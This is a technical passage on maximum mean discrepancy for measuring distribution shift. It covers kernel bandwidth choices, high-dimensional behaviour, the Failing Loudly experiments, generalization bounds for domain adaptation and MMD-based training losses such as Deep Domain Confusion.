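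The two datasets furthest from VQAv2 rise above the floor. TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture, scores about 22, and VizWiz, which consists of users' own photographs, scores between 23.02 and 23.75. Huang and colleagues conclude that MMD shows a similar trend to their main measure, which is true for these two datasets. But the published scale understates the gaps. VizWiz scores only 14% to 18% higher than the in-distribution data, but after subtracting 20 from both, its score is at least 18 times as large.

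At this width, identical embeddings alone could also produce the excess. Each identical pair within a sample adds 2/1,000² to MMD², or 0.02 on the table's scale, so 150 such pairs among the VizWiz examples could produce an excess of 3. The ordering breaks down for small shifts. With the pretrained model's joint embedding of picture and question, IV-VQA scores 20.06, slightly below the 20.08 of the in-distribution data.

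### The median heuristic

The median heuristic is the usual way to avoid both limits. It sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled sample, so a pair at that distance has a kernel value of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. Some papers leave out the 2 in the exponent's denominator, which gives 0.37 instead, so two papers that both report "the median heuristic" may have used different kernels. Reddi and colleagues point out that no theory explains when the heuristic is a good choice.

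The median distance reflects the overall spread of the data, which may have little to do with the scale of the difference between domains. If the data form several distant clusters and the domains differ only in the shape of each cluster, the median will be closer to the distance between clusters, and the kernel will be too wide to detect the difference well. Song and Chen (2021), in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, make this point about a version of MMD that averages over blocks of data. They also found that this version had low power against a change in variance, even after a search for the best width. MMD adds the average similarity within the source to the average similarity within the target. If one domain is more spread out, its average is lower and the other's is higher, so the two partly cancel in the sum. Song and Chen add a statistic based on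 the difference between the two averages, and their test detected changes in variance more often than the existing fast tests.

The other weakness is that if an analyst recomputes the median for each of several targets, each MMD² comes from a different kernel. Take two tight clusters of equal size, one from each domain, separated by a distance D. Slightly more than half of all pairs consist of one source point and one target point, so the median distance is D. The kernel value is then 0.607 between the clusters and close to 1 within each cluster, so MMD² is 2 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.79. Moving the target ten times further away leaves MMD² at 0.79, because the median grows by the same factor. An analyst who wants to rank targets should therefore use one fixed width for all of them, for example the median distance within the source data.

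Even with the same kernel and sample size, two pairs of distributions with equal MMD can differ in how easy they are to tell apart. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of 30-dimensional distributions with a true MMD² of 0.005 and tested them using 50 points per sample. The p-values were smaller for pairs whose mean embeddings had a larger norm, which happens when the points of each distribution lie close together. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide MMD² by 4 − ‖μ_S‖² − ‖μ_T‖² (for a kernel with a maximum of 1). This divisor lies between 2 and 4, so the correction can change the ratio of two MMD² values by at most a factor of two.

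The test by Zhou and colleagues also checks whether the distance between two domains exceeds a tolerance ε, rather than whether the domains are equal. This is closer to what a user of a model wants to know. The permutation test does not work here because, if the domains may differ by up to ε, source and target points are no longer interchangeable, and shuffling them no longer simulates the null hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues instead take the threshold from a normal approximation.

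### Kernels learned from the data

A Gaussian kernel treats every region of the input space and every direction in the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, demonstrate the limitation with nine clusters on a plane. Both distributions have the same cluster centres, but in one of them every cluster is round, and in the other each cluster is stretched in its own way. No single width suits all nine clusters. Liu and colleagues therefore train a neural network φ and use the kernel

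k(x, x') = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(x')) + ε] q(x, x'),

where κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs and ε is a small positive number. The term with ε guarantees that the kernel is characteristic even if the network merges inputs.

They train the network by maximising MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, a ratio that determines the power of the test in large samples. MMD² alone can be increased just by multiplying the kernel by a large number. In their comparison on four datasets, maximising it gave an average power of 0.65, against 0.76 for the ratio. They train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest, because a kernel fitted to the test points would also fit chance differences between them.

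How much a learned kernel gains over a Gaussian kernel of optimised width depends on the data. On physics measurements with four features and 3,000 points per sample, the learned kernel had a power of 0.40 and the Gaussian kernel 0.38. With 200 real handwritten digits and 200 generated ones, the figures were 0.56 and 0.19. The most relevant experiment for distribution shift compared CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect a matching test set. Image classifiers are substantially less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, but an earlier test had not found a difference between the images. With about 1,000 test images from each set, the learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of runs and the Gaussian kernel in 32%.

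Another common approach is to train a classifier to tell source from target and check whether its accuracy exceeds 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that the distance of this accuracy from 50% is also an MMD, with a kernel that depends only on the sign of the classifier's score.

Later work has mostly tried to make results depend less on the choice of kernel. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE combine a fixed set of kernels, so they need no separate training data. *DUAL* (2025) learns a varied set of kernels instead. On the dataset of clusters, all three methods lost power when they started from randomly chosen kernels rather than sensible ones, though DUAL, which then optimises its kernels, lost less. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) trains several deep kernels and averages them, because training results depend on the random starting point. The median heuristic remains a standard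 baseline. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) includes it alongside a width chosen on half of the data and a width chosen with extra samples that a real user would not have.

A learned kernel is less suited to measuring shift than to detecting it. Training adapts the kernel to one pair of domains, so its MMD² is not comparable with the value for another pair. Training also emphasises whatever difference is easiest to detect, which might be a camera setting unrelated to the labels.

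### High dimension

Features often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and kernel tests don't necessarily work well in high dimension. Reddi and colleagues show that the true MMD² can shrink much faster than the error of its estimate as the dimension grows. Some researchers have believed that the tests work well there because the error shrinks at the same rate in any dimension as the sample grows.

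Whether it does depends on how the difference between the distributions changes with dimension. If the target's mean is shifted by 1 in every coordinate, each new dimension adds evidence and the test keeps its power. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should keep the difficulty of the problem constant, and they measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. For normal distributions with variance 1 in each coordinate, a shift of 1 in a single coordinate keeps the divergence at 0.5 in any dimension. Their formula for this case gives the following true values:

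| Dimension d | MMD² with σ = √d | MMD² with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | below 10⁻²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | practically zero |

The typical distance between two points grows in proportion to √d, so a fixed kernel width eventually becomes much smaller than the distances between points. The median heuristic increases the width with these distances, but MMD² still falls roughly as 1/d. At d = 1,000, with 1,000 points in each sample and σ = √d, pairing each point with itself adds about 0.0013 to the biased estimate on average, more than three times the true MMD².

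In the experiments of Reddi and colleagues, test power fell as dimension increased for every kernel width they tried. The median heuristic gave the highest power for normal distributions with different means, but much larger widths worked better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel.

Later theory describes which differences remain detectable in high dimension. If the variation is not concentrated in a few directions, all the squared distances between points are nearly equal. Over such a small range the kernel is nearly a straight line, so the calculation for the wide kernel applies again. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, work out how this changes as the total number of points N grows with the dimension p. When N grows more slowly than √p, the test responds only to the means and the total variance. When N grows more slowly than p^(3/2), it responds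 to the means and covariances, but if the distributions differ only in skewness or finer aspects of shape, its power is no higher than its false alarm rate. When N grows faster, the test also responds to higher moments.

For p = 1,000, √p is about 32 and p^(3/2) is about 32,000. These are growth rates, not exact cut-offs, but they suggest that with a few thousand images and a thousand features, MMD mostly compares means and covariances, even with a characteristic kernel. The theory assumes that the variance is spread over many directions. If a network's features vary mainly along a few directions, the effective dimension is lower and the test may do better.

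Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, do not assume Yan and Zhang's specific model of the data but reach a compatible result. At moderately high dimension, their version of the test can detect differences in means, variances, covariances and higher-order features. They also cite earlier findings that MMD tests can fail when the dimension is far above the sample size, if each feature has the same distribution in both domains and only the dependence between features has changed.

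### *Failing Loudly*

The standard early experiment on these choices is in *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They asked which combination of representation and test detects a shift from the fewest unlabelled target examples. They applied artificial shifts to test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The shifts included Gaussian noise, rotation combined with translation and zoom, adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of some images of one class, which changes the label shares. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of target images (10 to 10,000).

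Rabanser and colleagues compared two tests on several representations of the images: the raw pixels, two linear reductions to 32 dimensions, the 32-dimensional codes of a trained and an untrained autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it), and the outputs of a classifier trained on the source. The first was an MMD permutation test with the median heuristic. The second ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension separately and rejected equality if the smallest p-value was below 0.05 divided by the number of dimensions. They ran MMD only up to 1,000 target images because of the computation it requires. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

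| Representation | Separate tests, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Classifier's class probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The separate tests did about as well as MMD overall, which was surprising because they ignore dependence between dimensions and their strict threshold reduces their power. The best method was separate tests on the classifier's ten class probabilities. With 1,000 images, it detected 70% of the shifts, while MMD on the same probabilities detected only half, so the choice of test mattered as well as the choice of representation. With 100 images, a classifier trained to tell source from target did worse than either, detecting 21%.

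Testing the classifier's outputs has some theoretical support under label shift. If the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible, an analyst can use it to recover the target's label shares, and any change in those shares changes the distribution of predictions. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked for shifts that break the label-shift assumption. The outputs are also convenient to test because they have few dimensions and anyone with a classifier already has them.

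The average detection rates depend on the mix of shifts, so a different selection could change the ranking of the methods. At 1,000 images, the best separate tests detected weak noise in 10% of cases and the best MMD test in 7%. For strong noise, the rates were 87% and 100%, respectively.

Since a detected shift may be harmless, Rabanser and colleagues propose a check that needs a few labels. They train a classifier to separate source from target, have someone label the target examples it most confidently assigns to the target, and treat the shift as harmful if the original model's accuracy on those examples is low. They report that 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample were enough to approximate target accuracy well. But the selected examples are the most unusual ones, so if only part of the target has shifted, the check will tend to exaggerate the loss in accuracy on the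 target as a whole.

### What a layer hides and what it exaggerates

A feature map can hide a shift that matters. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and a classifier is 90% accurate on each, until a change of lighting makes it misclassify 60% of each. It still predicts "cat" for half of the images, so a test on its predicted classes cannot detect the shift, even though the classifier's accuracy has fallen to 40%. A test on the pixels could detect the change of lighting. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any feature map that gives different inputs the same value can miss shifts, but speculate that such cases are very rare unless someone constructs them deliberately.

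The opposite error is to detect a shift that does not affect the classifier's accuracy. In one of their experiments, the source contained photographs of 100 objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the target showed the same objects from 180° to 355°. The tests clearly detected this shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They even found a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, where the sixes are drawn slightly differently, and their check classed it as harmless.

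MMD computed on a classifier's second-to-last layer can still count shifts that do not affect the predictions. Suppose that this layer has 512 features and the last layer computes ten class scores as weighted sums of them. The scores then depend on at most ten independent directions in the feature space, and at least 502 others have no effect. A Gaussian kernel gives all 512 directions the same weight. With a wide kernel of bandwidth σ, a shift of 3 along a direction that does not affect the scores contributes about 9/σ² to MMD², while a shift of 1 along a direction that changes the predictions contributes about 1/σ².

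If two domains have the same distribution at one layer, they have the same distribution at every later layer, because each layer is computed from the one before. Later layers can therefore remove a difference between the domains but not create one. MMD values need not fall from layer to layer, though, because each layer has its own scale. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes no predictions. But with a fixed wide kernel, it makes MMD² at that layer 100 times as large, and with a fixed narrow kernel, the biased estimate falls to its minimum of 1/m + 1/n. Setting the kernel width in proportion to the median distance within the source features removes this dependence on scale, but MMD still gives equal weight to directions that the classifier ignores.

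## What a small discrepancy guarantees about target error

Despite its blind spots, a small MMD would still be useful if it limited how much worse a classifier can do on the target than on the source. Learning theorists have proved inequalities of this kind, called generalization bounds. A bound holds for every classifier in a chosen set, so it describes the worst case and does not predict how a particular classifier will do. Bounds based on the distance between two input distributions also need a term or an assumption about the labels, and most criticism of these bounds concerns that part.

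### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Shai Ben-David and co-authors published the best-known bound in 2007 and a fuller version in 2010. It covers classification into two classes. For every classifier h in a set H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(P_S, P_T) + λ*

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target, and d is a distance between the two input distributions. The last term, λ*, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

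Any two classifiers from H disagree on some region of inputs, and the share of source inputs in that region may differ from the share of target inputs. The value of d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers. Redko and colleagues explain that an analyst can estimate d without labels by checking how well a classifier separates source inputs from target inputs. The result depends on H. In one of their illustrations, a linear classifier fails to separate two mixed samples but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the same two domains are close for linear classifiers and far apart for nonlinear ones.

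In the proof, ε_S(h, h') is the share of source inputs on which h and h' disagree, ε_T(h, h') is the same share for target inputs, and h* is the classifier with the lowest joint error.

1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of d, the rate of disagreement changes by at most ½ d between the domains. So ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d.
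3. Wherever h and h* disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two error rates of h* sum to λ*.

Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate ε_S(h) and d, but estimating λ* requires target labels. Redko and colleagues mark such terms as non-estimable in their table of published bounds, and 16 of its 24 entries contain one. For target B in the opening example, where the labels are reversed, d is zero, but every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ* = 1. The bound on the target error of "predict Y = X" is then 0.1 + 0 + 1 = 1.1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

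Redko and colleagues recount two 2010 theorems by Ben-David and co-authors about methods that learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The theorems show that a small d or a small λ* alone does not guarantee a low target error, even under covariate shift. Whichever one is small, for any such method there are problems on which it has at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more. A better proof therefore could not remove either term from the bound.

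An example from the same work shows that d can be tiny while λ* is close to 1. It places 100 target points and 100 source points alternately along a line from 0 to 1, starting with a target point. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. H contains the threshold rules, which predict 1 below some value and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no input occurs in both domains. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and an interval holds at most one more point from one domain than from the other, so ½ d is 0.01. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the MMD is at most 0.005, because each target point can be paired with a source point 0.005 away. But the best joint error, λ*, is 0.99, and the rule that always predicts 0 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1.

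### The same argument with MMD

Only step 2 of the proof uses the distance between the input distributions, so another distance can take its place. MMD is the largest difference in means among functions of norm 1 or less in the kernel's space. A function of norm L is L times a function of norm 1, so its mean differs between the domains by at most L × MMD. Now suppose that the disagreement between any two classifiers in H, seen as a function of the input, has a norm of at most L. Then

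ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L × MMD(P_S, P_T) + λ*.

Redko and colleagues list a bound of this type from 2015, for regression, and it too has a non-estimable term.

Under covariate shift λ* can go. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic TMoE*, put the norm condition on the expected loss of h at each input x. This function is then the same in both domains, and its two means are the source error and the target error, so

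|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ L × MMD(P_S, P_T).

The classifier from the first section, which is wrong in 40% of cases with X = 0 and 10% of cases with X = 1, shows how L and MMD interact. The smallest norm of any function with values 0.4 at 0 and 0.1 at 1 satisfies L² = (0.4² + 0.1² − 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 × c)/(1 − c²), where c is the kernel value between the two points. The classifier's source error is 25%, and its true error in the target, where X = 0 in 90% of cases, is 37%.

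| Kernel width σ | MMD | Smallest L | L × MMD | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.566 | 0.412 | 0.233 | 48.3% |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.438 | 0.156 | 40.6% |
| 10 | 0.040 | 3.01 | 0.120 | 37.0% |

The widest kernel gives by far the smallest MMD, by far the largest L, and the tightest bound. But an analyst can't infer anything about target error from the MMD of 0.040 alone, because L could be anything. All three bounds apply equally to the target with 90% ones, where the true error is 13%. The inequality limits the size of the change in error but not its direction.

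This example has a finite L because it has only two inputs. Functions in the space of a Gaussian kernel are smooth, but the disagreement between two classifiers jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary. If the inputs vary continuously, no finite L allows such a jump, so the MMD bound does not apply to the error rate of an ordinary classifier. It applies to smooth losses. The most favourable case is regression with predictors whose norm in a Gaussian kernel's space is at most Λ, which is not guaranteed for a deep network. The squared difference of two such predictors then has a norm of at most 4Λ² in the space of a Gaussian kernel whose width is smaller by a factor of √2.

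A finite L can also be too large for the bound to be useful. In the example with alternating points, the rule that always predicts 0 has loss 0 at every source point and 1 at every target point. A smooth function that takes these values must go up and down a hundred times within one unit, so its norm is very large. The bound still holds, but it multiplies the tiny MMD by that norm.

Zhu and colleagues use their theorem to justify monitoring MMD. Their system forecasts time series with a group of small networks and evaluates whether to add another when the MMD² between a reference window and the current window exceeds its recent average by three standard deviations. They argue correctly that a rise in MMD raises the upper limit on the error, but the error itself can stay the same or fall, as in the target with 90% ones. The theorem also assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, while the paper's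 problem statement has it changing over time. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the system's squared error was 10.4% lower than that of competing methods. This is some evidence for the design as a whole, but the theorem does not explain the gain.

### Perfect alignment with a joint error of 1

Many adaptation methods train a feature map g that keeps source error low and makes the feature distributions of the two domains alike. The usual justification is Ben-David's bound, since this training reduces its first two terms, source error and the divergence between domains. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which the feature distributions match exactly and the classifier has zero source error, but it misclassifies every target point.

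Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2, while target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. On the raw inputs, the rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either domain. The feature map g adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the MMD between them is zero with any kernel. But the label is now 1 above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. At each feature value, any classifier is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier that makes no errors on the source therefore misclassifies the entire target.

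A map g that instead flips the target interval, sending each target input x to 2 − x, would have worked. The features again fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and the target labels now agree with the source labels. Both maps give zero MMD and allow zero source error, but the target error is 1 with the original map and 0 with the flipped one. The unlabelled target data give no basis for choosing between them.

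Ben-David's bound still holds here. For rules that predict 1 on an interval, λ* is 0 on the raw inputs, and g raises it to 1. The mistake is to treat λ* as fixed and small while training changes the features. Johansson and colleagues prove that moving from X to Z = g(X) can never increase the divergence or lower the best joint error, because the classifiers that can be built on Z are a subset of those that can be built on X.

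Zhao and colleagues therefore replace λ* with a term that compares the labels directly. Let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the probabilities of label 1 at input x in the source and the target. Their upper bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d̃(P_S, P_T) + min( E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| ).

The distance d̃ is again the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any region where two classifiers disagree. The last term is the average gap between the two labelling rules over the source or target inputs, whichever average is smaller. The 2007 paper by Ben-David and co-authors already contained a similar inequality, with a cruder distance taken over all possible regions.

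Under covariate shift the labelling term is zero, so a small source error and a small distance guarantee a small target error. In the aligned feature space of the example, the distance is 0 and a classifier can have source error 0, but the labelling term is 1, which equals that classifier's target error. The labelling term can also be larger than λ*. On the raw inputs it is 1/2, because the source rule, extended to the region between 1 and 2, gives label 1 everywhere there, while half of the target has label 0. For interval rules on the same inputs, λ* is 0. When the domains do not overlap, the labelling term depends on how one extends each rule to places where its domain has no data. Computing it also requires target labels, as λ* does.

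### What different label shares imply

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a level below which the joint error cannot fall. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average M:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, D_JS lies between 0 and 1. Its square root, d_JS, satisfies the triangle inequality. Write d_JS(Y) for the distance between the label shares of the two domains and d_JS(Z) for the distance between their feature distributions. If d_JS(Y) is at least as large as d_JS(Z), then for every classifier h on the features

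ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ ( d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z) )².

The proof follows the predictions. A classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predicted label shares of the two domains are at most d_JS(Z) apart. Within one domain, the predicted shares and the true shares are at most the square root of the error rate apart. Going from the true source shares to the predicted source shares, on to the predicted target shares and from there to the true target shares gives

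d_JS(Y) ≤ √ε_S(h) + d_JS(Z) + √ε_T(h),

and squaring gives the bound, because (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b).

Suppose that label 1 has a share of 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target, and that the features are perfectly aligned. The average share is 0.7. The two KL terms are 0.126 and 0.168 bits, so their average, D_JS, is 0.147, and the joint error is at least half of that, about 7.3%.

Counting predictions gives a much tighter lower bound in this case. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts label 1 at the same rate r in both. The source error is at least |r − 0.5| and the target error is at least |r − 0.9|, so they sum to at least 40%. A classifier with no source errors is therefore wrong on at least 40% of the target. The Jensen–Shannon bound is loose here, but it also covers features that are only partly aligned, and Tachet des Combes and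 colleagues extended it to any number of classes.

Conversely, a classifier that is perfect in both domains needs features whose distributions differ between them. If each class sits at a single point of the feature space and the two points are one unit apart, the MMD² for these label shares is 0.126 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Training that pushes the MMD² to zero must introduce errors.

In the two-interval example, the lower bound is zero although the joint error is 1. Each class makes up half of each domain, so d_JS(Y) is zero. The bound depends on the labels only through their proportions, so it does not reflect that the classes have swapped places, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

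Zhao and colleagues ran experiments on three sets of digit images: MNIST, USPS (digits from US mail) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). The proportion of each digit differs among the sets. They reduced all images to 16 × 16 grey pixels and trained a small network with adversarial alignment, in which a second network is trained to distinguish source features from target features and the feature map is trained to prevent this. On four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose within fewer than ten iterations, then declined gradually while source training accuracy kept improving. Further runs on artificially unbalanced datasets showed the same pattern.

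The decline fits the theory, since alignment lowers accuracy when label shares differ, but it does not prove that label shares were the cause in the digit experiments. Alignment that matches the wrong classes, as in the example of the two intervals, would also lower target accuracy while source accuracy rises. The method does not minimise MMD, but the argument about label shares applies to any method that makes the two feature distributions equal.

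### Coverage and lost information

Under covariate shift, a model can learn the right label for every target input if the source contains enough similar examples, even when the two domains contain them in very different proportions. Johansson and colleagues object that distances such as MMD penalise these differences in proportion and can miss target inputs that the source does not cover.

Two cases with inputs 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel of width 1 illustrate the objection. In the first, 10% of source inputs and all target inputs are 1, so the source covers the target, and MMD² is 0.637. In the second, all source inputs are 0 and 10% of target inputs are 1, so the source has no examples of those inputs, but MMD² is 0.008, about eighty times smaller. The small MMD in the second case is still partly informative, because the uncovered inputs can add at most 10 percentage points to the target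 error. But the first case is the only one in which an analyst can find the correct label for every target input. Johansson and colleagues make the same point with two pairs of densities, where the pair with incomplete coverage has the smaller MMD.

Their own bound separates the two problems:

target error ≤ reweighted source error + U + η.

U measures how much of the target the source fails to cover. It is the target's probability mass minus the source's in the region where the source density is below a small threshold and the target density is at least as high as the source density. In the example with inputs 0 and 1, using probabilities in place of densities and a threshold below 0.1, U is zero in the first case and 0.1 in the second. For the paper's pairs of densities, U is 0 where the source covers the target and 0.33 where it does not. Unlike MMD, U depends on which domain is the source.

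Outside the marked region, the bound reweights source examples by the ratio of target to source density, which can reduce the effective sample size. In the first case, the 10% of source examples with X = 1 receive a weight of 10 and the others a weight of zero, so a sample of 1,000 has an effective size of about 100. A higher threshold avoids large weights but counts more of the target as uncovered. If the two domains do not overlap at all, the bound is uninformative.

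The last term, η, comes from information that the feature map destroys. It is the target error minus the error the classifier would have if P(Y|Z) were the same in the target as in the source. In target A, if the map merges 0 and 1, a classifier can only predict a constant. Always predicting 0 gives a source error of 50% and a target error of 82%, so η is 0.32. Always predicting 1 gives a target error of 18%, so η is −0.32. MMD on the features is zero in both cases. η is zero if g merges no inputs, or if the lost information matters equally in both domains. Otherwise, estimating η requires target labels, so this bound also has an unobservable part. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that η tends to be larger for maps that lose more information, and suggest this as a reason to train networks that can reconstruct the input from the features.

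Alignment improves target accuracy in some digit experiments and lowers it in others. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits laid over random photographs, so its images look unlike any in MNIST, and the raw source inputs don't cover the target. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results in which training on MNIST alone gave more than 55% accuracy on MNIST-M, adaptation with unlabelled images more than 80%, and training with target labels more than 95%. A useful aligned representation therefore exists for this pair, and alignment methods can come fairly close to it. In a second set of tests, they removed some digit classes from the target, so the source still covered the target but the label proportions differed. Training on source labels alone then often did better than alignment.

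### Matching classes instead of whole domains

The upper bounds so far split the shift into a change in P(X) and a change in P(Y|X). *Beyond H-Divergence* (Shui, Chen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the joint distribution. It bounds the gap between target and source error by a constant times the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two joint distributions, then splits that divergence either into P(X) and P(Y|X) or into P(Y) and P(X|Y). The printed constant for error rates, 1/√2, is too small. If every source label is 0 and every target label is 1, always predicting 0 gives error rates of 0 and 1, a gap of 1. The divergence is then at its maximum of 1, so the printed bound would limit the gap to 0.71. With natural logarithms, a constant of √2 is sufficient. The two ways of splitting the divergence do not depend on the constant.

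The split into P(Y) and P(X|Y) is more practical because examples can be sorted by label, whereas two examples rarely share the same input or feature vector. But target labels are missing, so methods usually substitute pseudo-labels, the model's own predictions. Shui and colleagues warn that bad pseudo-labels make a method match the wrong classes.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues built a theory on this split. They say that a feature map satisfies generalized label shift if

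P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y) for every class y.

Generalized label shift allows the two domains to have different label shares, and the raw inputs of a class to look different, as long as the features of that class do not. For example, a feature map might extract the contour of a digit, and contours from MNIST and USPS may look alike even though the images do not. It is compatible with a perfect classifier whatever the label shares are, but full alignment of the two domains rules out a perfect classifier when the shares differ.

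If the condition holds, a classifier has the same error rate on each class in both domains, and only the mix of classes changes. Let B be the highest error rate on any class in the source. Then source and target error add up to at most 2B, and they differ by at most B times the sum of the absolute differences in label shares. If one of two classes makes up 0.5 of one domain and 0.9 of the other, this sum is 0.8. For B = 0.1, the two errors then differ by at most 8 percentage points and add up to at most 20%, whereas they add up to at least 40% when the features of the whole domains are aligned. If the condition holds only approximately, the bound on the difference gains a second term, 2(k − 1) times the largest difference between the domains in how often the classifier mistakes one class for another, where k is the number of classes.

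Without target labels, an analyst can check only one consequence of generalized label shift. If each source example is weighted by the target share of its class divided by the source share, the weighted source features have the same distribution as the target features. This match can also occur when the condition fails. In the example of the two intervals, the source and target label shares are equal, so every weight is 1 and the features match perfectly, yet the classes are swapped.

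Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a match is sufficient if the feature space divides into regions, one per class, and each region holds all the examples of its class from both domains. The two-interval example violates this condition because the features above 1/2 belong to label 1 in the source and to label 0 in the target. Nobody can verify the condition without target labels. They also show that, when the weighted features match and the source error is zero, generalized label shift holds exactly when the target error is zero, so assuming generalized label shift in that case is equivalent to assuming zero target error.

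The 2024 paper *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* extends this work by comparing the target with the reweighted source instead of the original. It derives a tighter upper bound and a lower bound, and concludes from them that correcting for generalized label shift is both sufficient and necessary for successful transfer.

Under label shift, matching each class across domains can leave the whole domains mismatched, and for two classes the remaining MMD can be calculated exactly. If the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, the domains' mean embeddings differ only because they mix the classes in different proportions. The MMD between the domains then equals the absolute difference in the share of label 1 multiplied by the MMD between the two classes. With shares of 0.5 and 0.9, it is 0.4 times the MMD between the classes. Features that separate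 the classes more clearly make classification easier, but under label shift they also increase the MMD between the domains.

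## Reducing MMD in training: whole-domain and class-by-class alignment

A bound on target error that adds a distance between feature distributions to the source error suggests a way to train a network, which is to lower both at once. The usual loss has two parts:

loss = classification loss on labelled source examples + λ × MMD²(source features, target features)

The MMD term needs no labels, so unlabelled target examples can influence the features. The researcher chooses the weight λ to balance fitting the source labels against making the source and target features similar.

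### One layer: Deep Domain Confusion

Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) applied this loss to an image classifier in *Deep Domain Confusion*. They started from AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and inserted a narrow extra layer near the end. At each training step, a batch of source images and a batch of target images pass through the same weights. The source images supply the classification loss, and both batches supply the MMD at the extra layer. The paper computes MMD as the distance between the two average feature vectors, as with a linear kernel, so it doesn't measure differences in spread or shape.

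Tzeng and colleagues set λ to 0.25. They warn that a very small value has no effect and that a very large one pulls all points together, which makes the classes hard to separate. The network can also lower MMD just by shrinking its features, so a fall in MMD during training does not prove that the domains have become more alike.

Tzeng and colleagues also used MMD to design the network. On one pair of domains, the layer with the smallest MMD gave the best target accuracy and the layer with the largest gave the worst, so they placed the extra layer after the best one. They then trained networks with extra layers between 64 and 4,096 units wide and chose 256, where MMD was smallest, which was a reasonable width but not the most accurate one. The layer comparison is weak evidence for MMD as a guide, since it covers only the fully connected layers, each with its own scale.

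The test data were Office-31, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Without target labels, Deep Domain Confusion averaged 81.2% accuracy over three transfers, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Most of this gain did not come from MMD. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) later compared the method with an AlexNet fine-tuned on source labels alone. Over all six transfers between the three domains, the plain network averaged 70.1% and Deep Domain Confusion 70.6%.

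### Several layers and kernels: the Deep Adaptation Network

Long and colleagues proposed the Deep Adaptation Network, which adds up MMD² over several layers:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ MMD²(source features at layer l, target features at layer l)

In AlexNet, the sum runs over all three fully connected layers. Earlier work had found that the first layers of a network learn general features and the last ones learn features specific to the dataset. Long and colleagues therefore kept the first three convolutional layers fixed, fine-tuned the last two and aligned the fully connected layers.

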